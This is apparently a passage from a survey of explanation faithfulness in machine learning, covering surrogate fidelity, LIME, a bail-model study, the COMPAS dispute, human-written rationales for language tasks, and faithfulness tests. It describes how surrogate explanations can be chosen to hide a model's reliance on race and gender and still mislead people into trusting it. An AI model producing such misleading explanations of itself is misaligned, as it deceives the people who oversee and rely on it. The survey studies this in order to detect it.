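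A model can fail this test because it misread the edited image, which is closer to the fault that the phrase-critic checks for than to a false account of the model's reasons. A pass is also weak evidence, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) described an earlier version of the test, which required the output to change whenever an edit altered something the explanation called decisive. The 2026 version accepts an unchanged answer if the rest of the image still supports it. That is fairer to a model that relies on several cues, but it would let the water-based grebe classifier through. After an edit to the beak, the classifier would still output "western grebe", the long white neck would still support that label, and the generator could pass by citing the neck instead.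 Replacing the water would expose the problem, but the test edits only what an explanation mentions, and neither sentence mentions water.

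## Simple models fitted to imitate bail and recidivism predictors

A surrogate is a working model, like the decision tree that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their search-and-rescue agents. People can run it on new inputs, which they can't do with a written explanation such as a sentence about a grebe's beak. To build a surrogate, researchers collect the target model's outputs on many inputs. They then fit a model short enough to read, such as a few if-then rules or a linear formula, to those outputs instead of to the true outcomes. They usually call the target model a black box, because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

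A global surrogate imitates the target model on all inputs, and a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. For either kind, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(S(x), B(x))]

Here B is the target model, S is the surrogate and E is the average over the cases x in the data. If the loss ℓ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, a fidelity of 0.95 means the models agree on 95% of cases. As with the bank's income rule, a high score doesn't show that the two models used the same inputs.

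### Agreement on 950 defendants out of 1,000

Suppose a court's model flags defendants as risky if, and only if, they live in the east of the city. Its developer fits a surrogate to predict the model's outputs from the defendants' court records alone, and gets the rule "risky if the defendant has ever missed a court date". The numbers of defendants in the table are invented.

| | Missed a court date | Never missed one |
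|---|---|---|
| Lives in the east | 380 | 30 |
| Lives elsewhere | 20 | 570 |

The model flags the 410 people in the first row, and the rule flags the 400 people in the first column. They agree on 380 + 570 = 950 defendants, so fidelity is 95%. But the rule misdescribes how the model decided in all 1,000 cases. The model would not have flagged any of the 380 people whom both flag if they had lived elsewhere, whatever their record.

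A rule about addresses would have agreed with the model every time, but the surrogate couldn't include one because the developer left addresses out of its inputs. Even a surrogate that has every input can use the wrong one. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two inputs are always equal. The target model uses one and the surrogate uses the other, yet the surrogate has perfect fidelity.

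They also give a limit on how much fidelity a surrogate loses when its developer bars certain inputs. Suppose the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the target model on a share d of cases, and the best predictor without the barred inputs disagrees with it on a share r. Let a be the extra disagreement from making a readable imitation of that predictor avoid the barred inputs too. (The paper's definition of a has its two terms the wrong way round.) Some surrogate without the barred inputs then disagrees with the target model on at most

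d + 2r + a

of cases. If d is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, its fidelity is at least 94%. The term r is small when other inputs give away the barred ones, as postcodes often give away race. A developer can therefore hide an input most easily when the rest of the data reveals it.

### How LIME explains one output

The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It divides an input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then removes parts at random, thousands of times, and runs the target model on each altered version. Finally, it fits a short formula to the results, giving more weight to versions that are close to the original:

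ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

In this objective, f(z) is the target model's output on an altered input z, and g is a candidate formula. Its input is z′, a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original input x remain. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short. For text, it rules out formulas with more than K words.

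Removing parts at random would help explain the court's model. If a defendant from the east has missed a court date, LIME can remove either fact or both. The model outputs 1 when the address remains and 0 when it doesn't, so the fitted formula gives the address a weight of 1 and the missed date a weight of 0. The two facts nearly always occur together in the court's files, but LIME separates them by running the model on cases that aren't in the files.

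Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain a model well if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The parts of the input that LIME uses in its explanations can also be unsuitable. For example, no single patch of a photograph explains why a model labels sepia images "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling introduces uncertainty, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to it because it weights the samples.

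### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how a misleading surrogate affects people's trust. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 inputs and showed whether the person had fled or committed a new crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which inputs a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

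The researchers then built a target model that used race and gender instead of the two inputs the students wanted. One of its rules flagged a Black man as risky if he didn't pay rent. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out whether people who knew how it worked would trust it.

To explain the model, they adapted MUSE, a method that picks if-then rules from a list of candidates by weighing readability against fidelity. For two of their three surrogates, they deleted every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender. For two of the three, they changed the scoring to favor rules that included the inputs the students wanted. The selected rules still gave almost the same outputs as the target model, because other inputs carried much of the same information.

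Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the target model or one surrogate and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed hearings | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
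| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates were almost equally good imitations, so fidelity can't explain the difference in trust. In their written reasons, the students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared. Each group had only about ten people, so one person could move a figure by ten points, but the gap between the groups that saw race and gender and those that didn't is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but the warning evidently had little effect.

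Students who saw the second surrogate reached the right verdict, but that surrogate wasn't faithful either, since it included jail terms and missed hearings, which the model never used. The remaining six students could ask MUSE for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that readers are harder to mislead when they can choose the question than when they get a single finished explanation.

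### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should stop using this kind of explanation. If an explanation matched the target model completely, people could use it in place of the model, so if they still need the model, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.

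Rudin thinks it matters more that an explanation can match a black box's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features, as the court's surrogate did. She would call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would at least stop readers from mistaking them for descriptions of how the model works.

She recommends using a model that people can read from the start, so that its rules are the actual reasons for its outputs. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In the bail study, a court could do the same by using the third surrogate in place of the target model. The stated reasons would then be true, and lawyers could inspect and dispute the rule. But about 98% of defendants would get the same result as before, so most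 of any racial disparity would remain.

### Does COMPAS depend on race?

Rudin's main example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters studied more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and used a statistical formula to relate the scores to race and other factors. With prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for violent crime. ProPublica wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race".

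Rudin considers this formula a surrogate that uses race, and she thinks ProPublica was wrong to infer that COMPAS uses race too. In her view, COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. COMPAS also seems to be non-linear, whereas the formula was linear.

A small invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 10 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Half the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The following linear formula reproduces every score exactly:

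score = 16 − 0.4 × age + 2 (for group A only)

The score doesn't use group membership. The extra 2 points appear because a straight line can't follow the steep drop between ages 20 and 30, so the fitted formula uses group membership to compensate. Real groups overlap in age far more than these, so the distortion would be smaller, but a linear formula could still show an effect of race that isn't in the score.

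However, ProPublica may have been testing whether Black and white defendants with similar histories and outcomes got similar scores, rather than building a surrogate. Its formula included whether each person later reoffended, which makes sense in such a test but wasn't available to COMPAS when it produced the score. A difference in scores between the groups would matter to the defendants even if COMPAS never received their race. The formula is therefore better evidence about how scores differ between groups than about what COMPAS computes, and the phrase "isolated the effect of race" doesn't distinguish between the two.

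Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. So did *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder that concluded ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. The inputs are also in dispute. Rudin writes that calculating COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. The company, now called equivant, had objected to a similar claim in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, maintaining that most of the 137 items aren't predictors in the risk model. To settle which inputs the model uses, outsiders would need to see it or run it on the same defendant with one input changed, since fitting more formulas to the scores can't settle this.

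### When partial agreement helps

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded two years before Rudin that a short explanation usually can't be completely faithful. They think it is enough for an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the case in question. To test whether LIME finds the inputs a model uses, they trained readable classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

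This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between outputs, because the researchers compared the explanation with the inputs in the classifier's own rules. But they tested only classifiers simple enough to understand without LIME. Recall also measures only the share of the classifier's words that LIME found, so including words the classifier didn't use doesn't lower an explanation's score.

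In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from seeing the photographs twice, since no comparison group saw them again without explanations.

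Explanations also helped people who knew nothing about machine learning improve a classifier. The classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on its test set, partly because it relied on words like "Posting" in the message headers. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. Crowd workers used LIME's explanations to pick out words that looked irrelevant, and retraining without those words improved the classifier on the web pages. Each worker spent under four minutes on a round of picking words.

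An incomplete explanation was enough in both cases because it included the input that mattered for the decision. The bail surrogates agreed with their target on at least 97% of defendants, but two of them left out race and gender, the inputs the students most needed to know about. Some philosophers defend surrogates by comparing them with idealised scientific models, such as a frictionless plane, which misdescribe their subject but still help people understand it. That comparison fits the snow explanation but not the third bail surrogate, because a frictionless plane leaves out a minor factor, friction, and keeps gravity, while the surrogate largely left out the important inputs and kept minor ones.

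Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, sets a stricter condition: explanations should be presented as approximate and rigorously validated with empirical tests. How much error people should accept also depends on the setting. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, thinks that people need to know why a decision was reached when procedural justice is at stake, but that with many medical systems they might give up some understanding for better performance. Procedural justice is clearly at stake in bail decisions.

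### Explanations that work backwards

LIME removes inputs at random, but it can still pick the wrong input as the explanation. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, a 2025 paper, examines whether explanation methods work backward from the output to inputs that could justify it, instead of following how the inputs produce the output. It calls this explanatory inversion and introduces a score for how much an explanation relies on the output. The paper tested LIME and SHAP, another widely used method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, on synthetic datasets of tables, images and text. Both were prone to inversion, especially when the data contained spurious correlations.

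The court's surrogate has a simple form of the same fault. It was fitted to who had been flagged, and its rule used a trait those people shared instead of the reason the model flagged them. The paper's remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, checks an explanation by changing the inputs and observing the output. If the missed court date were deleted from a defendant's file, the model would still flag the defendant, which would expose the error. Without such a check, a language model that turns LIME's weights into a sentence would repeat the error more fluently. The paper proves that its remedy reduces inversion, but only as measured by its own score, and synthetic data may be easier than court records.

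### From the model to the world

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Helen Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of an accurate model doesn't show how the world works. They discuss neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left and right sides. A test confirmed this, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. They predicted it because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

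Testing at new hospitals catches only the false cues that fail there. The way staff position a patient for an X-ray might correlate with the diagnosis at every hospital researchers can test. A network that relied on positioning would pass every check, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing the network on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal it, but someone has to know enough about the disease and the procedure to arrange that case. According to Oh and Jin, even a network that was right about every possible patient could base its answers on something other than the disease itself.

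They conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that outside theory or experiments support them. Similarly, if a faithful explanation showed that a bail model relied on missed court dates, a court would know how the model worked but not why people miss hearings. Some may be avoiding trial, and others may have no way to get to court.

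## Human-written reasons for answers to language questions

Many systems that explain answers to language questions learned from text written by people, as the bird generator did, rather than from a target model's outputs, as surrogates do. The people who wrote the bird sentences only described what they saw, but the annotators for two popular datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, gave reasons for answers. Researchers used these reasons both to train explainers and to judge their explanations.

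### Reasons for the right answer

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written reasons to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered most, and then explained the label. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." One worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

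Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, built CoS-E in much the same way from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, "have fun". One worker explained, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The instructions were to explain why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but this "output" was the correct answer from the dataset, not a model's prediction.

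These reasons can't describe how a model reached its answer, because the workers never saw a model answer the questions. Models can also reach the right label in ways that no worker would mention. In SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise, and a model that reads only the hypothesis gets 67% of labels right. Suppose the premise is about a man riding a bicycle, and a model labels "The man is sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "sleeping". A person would explain that nobody rides a bicycle asleep. An explainer trained on such reasons would probably write the same, even though the model never used the information about the bicycle.

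Camburu and colleagues showed that explanations are harder than labels to get right from the hypothesis alone. They trained one network to write explanations and another to predict labels, without showing either one the premise. On the first 100 test pairs, the networks got about 7 explanations and 66 labels right. A correct explanation is therefore decent evidence that its writer used the premise. But it is little evidence that the label was based on the premise, since one part of a system can read the premise to write a reason while another part picks the label from the word "sleeping".

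### Human reasons as a yardstick

The usual automatic score was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated text shares with human reference texts. Camburu and colleagues' first system scored 22.40, close to the 22.51 that a third human worker's explanations scored when compared with the other two workers'. But only 35% of the system's explanations were correct, even among the pairs it had labelled correctly, so they stopped using BLEU and graded explanations by hand. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI typically compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand for the same reason.

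Hand grading doesn't test faithfulness either. Camburu and colleagues left out pairs with a wrong predicted label, because an explanation of a wrong label can't be correct. Yet someone debugging the system would most want to read those explanations. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that BLEU can reward the wrong explanation. If the correct answer is A and the model chose B, an explanation that argues for A scores higher, although it makes no sense as the model's reason for choosing B.

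Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each explanation supported the model's answer, whether or not the explanation was literally true. This is a fairer question because it doesn't penalise an explanation for defending a wrong answer. But the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

### Who explains, and when

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of combining an answer with an explanation. In two of them, the model explains itself, because a single network with shared weights produces both the answer and the explanation. The network can answer first and then use its answer to write the explanation, as Camburu and colleagues' first system did by starting each explanation with the predicted label. It can also produce both from the input, without using the answer to write the explanation.

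The other two use separate weights. Rajani and colleagues trained one language model to write an explanation before there was any answer, and a second model to answer from the question and the explanation. In Hase and colleagues' own design, the explainer writes an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model scores each answer with its explanation and picks the highest-scoring one. *NILE* (2020), by Kumar and Talukdar, does something similar for sentence pairs, with a different explainer for each label.

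On the hamburger question, an explainer of this kind might argue that friends eat together for fun, that hamburgers taste good and that they upset the stomach. If the second model picks "have fun", the user reads the first argument but isn't told why the model chose that answer over the other two.

The loan and bird explanations had no real link to the output. The bank's explainer, for example, writes only after the decision. In the separate-weight systems, the answering model reads the explanation before it answers, so the explanation can influence the answer. But the model also reads the question, so it may ignore the explanation.

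### Correcting for explanations that give away the answer

When Rajani and colleagues let a model read the human explanations at test time, its accuracy rose from 64% to about 90%. They called this an unfair setting, because the people who wrote the explanations had seen the answers. The correct answer appeared in 58% of the explanations, and many others revealed it less directly. Hase and colleagues estimate that a model can work out the label from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI.

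This label leakage inflates simulatability, so Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. Their observer, which they call the simulator, is a language model trained to predict the target model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the simulator could also predict from either one alone.

For each example, let c(x, e) be 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input x and the explanation e, and 0 if it doesn't. Let c(x) and c(e) be the same for the input alone and the explanation alone. The explanation's effect is

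c(x, e) − c(x)

which is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 if it makes no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if c(e) = 1. The score averages the effect within each group and then takes the plain average of the two groups:

LAS = ½ (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking ones)

Suppose a system writes 100 explanations. Sixty leak the label and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 percentage points. The other 40 don't leak and lower its accuracy by 2 points. The raw gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 points, but the adjusted score is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4. If 97% of the explanations leaked and the two effects stayed the same, the raw gain would rise to about 9.6, while the adjusted score would still be 4. A system therefore can't improve its adjusted score just by leaking more often. But the 3%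 that don't leak would determine half the score, so a few examples could change it a lot.

Hase and colleagues note that good explanations often leak, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. The adjustment doesn't treat leakage as a fault or remove leaking explanations, which still account for half of the score. Mayne and colleagues' normalised simulatability gain is a later, related score.

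### Scores with shared and separate weights

The table gives the adjusted scores in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the explanation | Weights | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Model, without using the answer | Shared | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Model, using its answer | Shared | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
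| Model, before the answer | Separate | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Model, one for each answer | Separate | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

The adjustment changed some systems' scores a lot. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was right 92% of the time with explanations from the shared-weight model that used its own answer when explaining, more often than with any other explanations. But that model's adjusted score was slightly negative. When a shared-weight model explained without using its answer, its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

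Systems with separate weights scored higher than those with shared weights in each matching pair, although one of the differences on SNLI is well within the margin of error. This is probably because the answering models in the separate-weight systems had read the explanations, so the explanations helped to produce the outputs that the simulator was predicting. The result doesn't necessarily show that an outside explainer can describe a model better than the model describes itself, and it doesn't carry over to an explainer that writes after the decision.

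The human scores measure how much people's explanations help the simulator predict the labels that people gave. No model's output is involved, so these scores aren't a standard of faithfulness either. If a system scores at the human level, its explanations are about as informative to the simulator as people's explanations, but they may have nothing else in common.

The scores also depend on the training run and the simulator. Across three random seeds, the lowest score on SNLI ranged from −15.83 to −4.66. When Hase and colleagues used another language model, RoBERTa-Large, as the simulator, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples, and their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29).

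One explanation justified the answer "garage" to a question about where a man found his old water hose by claiming that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This is false, but it corrected the simulator's wrong prediction, which earned it the maximum score of 1. The human simulator did no better with the explanation than without it.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a more serious problem. They replaced the premises with photographs and used a separate explainer that wrote after the target model had chosen a label, as the bank's does. The explainer's adjusted score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.047 when it received the photograph, the hypothesis and the label, and 0.068 when it received only the label. An explainer that receives only the label should do worse on any test of faithfulness.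 The difference is small, but the adjustment evidently doesn't remove the whole advantage of having the label.

Sia and colleagues' alternative uses the explanation to create a new input for the target model. Suppose a picture shows two women at a bar, the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar", the model outputs "contradiction", and the explanation is "Two women are not three women." If the model chose its label because of the number, changing "three" to "two" in the hypothesis should change the label to "entailment". If the label stays the same, the explanation probably left out what the model relied on. This test did give the label-only explanations a lower score than the full ones.

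The test also suits an outside explainer, because it requires only the target model's answers to new inputs. But it depends on a language model to rewrite the hypothesis correctly, and it assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason, which even human explanations often don't. In the main comparison between the test and people's judgements, the researchers removed cases where people's labels for the rewritten hypotheses didn't follow from the human explanations. With those cases included, the results were negative.

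### Pipelines that answer from the explanation alone

A stricter design hides the question from the answering model so that it can't ignore the explanation. The first model reads the input and writes an explanation, and the second answers from that explanation and any answer choices. Researchers have called such pipelines faithful by construction, because the answer can only come through the explanation. Camburu and colleagues built one for sentence pairs. It was about 82% accurate, compared with 84% for their shared-weight system, but they thought it gave more reason to trust that a correct label was chosen for the right reasons.

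Those grounds are weaker than they look. In e-SNLI, "A is a B" usually goes with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction. The first model could choose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and then write a sensible sentence containing "not", and the second model could predict the label from the word "not". The explanation would then have determined the answer without its stated reason being used.

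Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, identified two further problems. The first is that the explainer in a pipeline has to work out an answer to argue for, but it was never trained to answer. To test this, they trained a model to answer from human explanations, then gave it explanations from different sources. On the first version of CoS-E, it was right 85% of the time with human explanations, 62% with explanations from a model that used the same weights to explain and answer, and 53% with explanations from a pipeline's explainer. On e-SNLI the gap between the two kinds of model explanation was much smaller, 91% against 89%, perhaps because the explainer had far more examples of each label to learn from.

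Second, a human explanation often makes sense only together with the question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a good reason to choose "have fun", but a model that gets only this sentence and the three choices is missing the question. Adding the question raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on the first version of CoS-E, and from 69% to 81% on a later version with five choices instead of three. On e-SNLI the gain was only one point, probably because its workers had instructions to write self-contained explanations. An explainer trained on a dataset like CoS-E can therefore learn to leave out information that a pipeline needs.

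### Do the label and the reason depend on the same information?

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested shared-weight models, which don't have these problems but could still learn separate ways to answer and to explain. In the first of two checks, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's representation of the input. If the label and the explanation depend on each other, or on the same information, both should break down at about the same level of noise, and they did on all three datasets. On the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at a noise variance of 15, but at 20 neither its answer nor its explanation was valid.

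The second, more specific check used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input word would change an output. The researchers used them to find the words that mattered most to the label, masked those words throughout the data, retrained the model and measured the damage to its explanations. Masking these words harmed the explanations more than masking random ones did. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation also harmed the labels, so the models passed this check too.

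Wiegreffe and colleagues call both properties necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise check is especially weak, because enough noise will ruin anything a network does with its input. An outside explainer might pass even the second check, because a labelling model and a separate explainer would both need the words "stick" and "empty-handed", even if they used them in unrelated ways. Sia and colleagues similarly object to the noise check on the grounds that an explainer may write a different explanation whenever it receives a different label, and would then pass whether or not the original explanation was faithful.

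### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for individual explanations that were wrong about the model. Their first test inserts words that change the model's answer and checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model's label was "neutral". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label became "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", failed the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

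To find such words, they trained a language model to suggest insertions that fit a different label, and they also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together these changed the answer in 57% to 67% of test cases, depending on the system and dataset. When the answer changed, the explanation didn't mention any of the inserted words in 49% to 88% of cases. They checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanation that paraphrased the insertion.

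The second test builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. It works best on ComVE, a dataset in which the model must pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. One system was given a sentence about a man visiting a doctor to cure his sickness and another about a man going to a lawyer for the same purpose. It correctly rejected the sentence about the lawyer, explaining, "Lawyers do not treat people." When the researchers replaced the sentence about the doctor with this explanation, the system rejected the explanation and accepted the sentence about the lawyer.

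Most explanations in e-SNLI follow templates, so the researchers could turn them into premises and hypotheses. "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat" becomes the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". If the explanation were a sufficient reason, the label should still be "neutral", but the model predicted "entailment".

The table gives the share of all test cases in which each test found an unfaithful explanation.

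| Arrangement | Insertion, e-SNLI | Insertion, CoS-E | Insertion, ComVE | Rebuilt input, e-SNLI | Rebuilt input, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, without using the answer | 34.6% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 7.7% | 36.9% |
| Shared weights, using the answer | 31.1% | 48.6% | 42.9% | 7.8% | 40.3% |
| Separate weights, before the answer | 35.6% | 59.0% | 48.7% | 9.7% | 22.7% |
| Separate weights, one for each answer | 37.0% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 9.3% | 28.5% |

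The figures for rebuilt inputs on e-SNLI are low partly because the researchers could rebuild an input for only 39% to 45% of its test cases. Roughly a fifth of the cases with a rebuilt input failed.

Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the four arrangements. On the insertion test, separate weights did worse than shared weights in every matching pair, sometimes by less than a point. With rebuilt inputs on ComVE, separate weights did clearly better. The tests therefore don't show a general disadvantage for a separate explainer that writes before the answer. In all four arrangements, the explanations often missed a change that the researchers knew had mattered.

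These percentages don't measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The researchers tried several insertions for each input, and trying more would have found more failures. An inserted word can also make the model rely on another part of the input, and an explanation that mentions that part but not the inserted word may be faithful. Some insertions were odd, such as "semi-formal drummer", and a rebuilt input may be unlike anything in the training data. Passing the first test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would mention every inserted word and always pass.

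### Consistency and inner workings

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests which change a model's input and compare its outputs don't measure faithfulness. Such tests can show only whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent, and a perfectly consistent model could still produce the two through different internal processes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of the tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which would be surprising if the tests all measured one property.

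The objection holds for explanations that pass the test, but it matters less for those that fail, because Parcalabescu and Frank themselves consider consistency necessary for faithfulness. If a system labels its own stated reason as nonsense, we can doubt that the reason produced the answer without examining the system's weights. A failure is therefore good evidence against an explanation, as long as the changed input is fair. A pass is even weaker evidence of a shared process when a separate model writes the explanation, because the answer and the explanation come from different networks.

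Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the input unchanged, which avoids the problem of odd insertions. It uses SHAP to compare how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation. But two networks can give the same weight to "empty-handed" and use it differently, and Parcalabescu and Frank accept that they too are measuring consistency.

Researchers have kept revising the tests. Sun's July 2026 thesis describes a 2024 version of the insertion test, by Siegel and colleagues, that measures changes in the probabilities of the answers. The original test would not count an inserted word that cut the probability of "neutral" from 95% to 55%, because the answer would stay the same. A 2025 version by Matton and colleagues changes whole concepts instead of inserting words. Another, by Siegel and colleagues, works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't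 available.

Sun and her co-authors also used the insertion test to judge G-TEx, their new system for writing explanations. G-TEx first identifies the input words that matter most to the model's prediction, then uses them to guide the explanation. Its explanations did better on the test. This is encouraging, but the test measures whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, and an explanation guided by important words is more likely to mention it. The improvement would be more convincing on a test that didn't check for particular words.

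The revisions that best answer Parcalabescu and Frank's objection intervene on the model's hidden states (the activations inside its layers) and compare the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Sun cites examples from 2025 and 2026, but cautions that researchers still have to assume which states or concepts are relevant. Another difficulty is that a separate explainer that sees only the input and the answer, like the bank's, will change its explanation only if the intervention changes the answer.

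## Human descriptions of what a network's units respond to

People also write explanations of a network's units. A unit is any part that produces a single number for an input, such as one neuron. To label a unit, researchers run many inputs through the network, find the ones that activate the unit most, and ask someone to describe what those inputs have in common. That person sees the inputs but not the network's weights or predictions.

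Suppose this procedure labels a unit in the grebe classifier "pointy yellow beak". The label may mean only that photographs of such beaks raise the unit's activation. A stronger reading is that the unit represents beaks, so that its activation stands for a beak in any photograph rather than something that happens to accompany beaks in one collection. A reader may also assume that the unit contributes to the prediction "western grebe". That assumption is false for the water-based classifier, however well the unit detects beaks.

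### How MILAN learned to label units

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision models. For each unit, crowd workers saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the regions it responded to highlighted. Each worker wrote one sentence summarising everything in those regions, which took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. Three workers described each unit, producing about 60,000 descriptions in total.

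The researchers used the descriptions to train an explainer, MILAN, which looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the unit's set of highlighted images, and p(d | E) is the probability that a person who saw them would write the description d. An image-captioning network trained on the workers' descriptions estimates this probability. A language model trained on the same descriptions estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of descriptions that would suit almost any unit.

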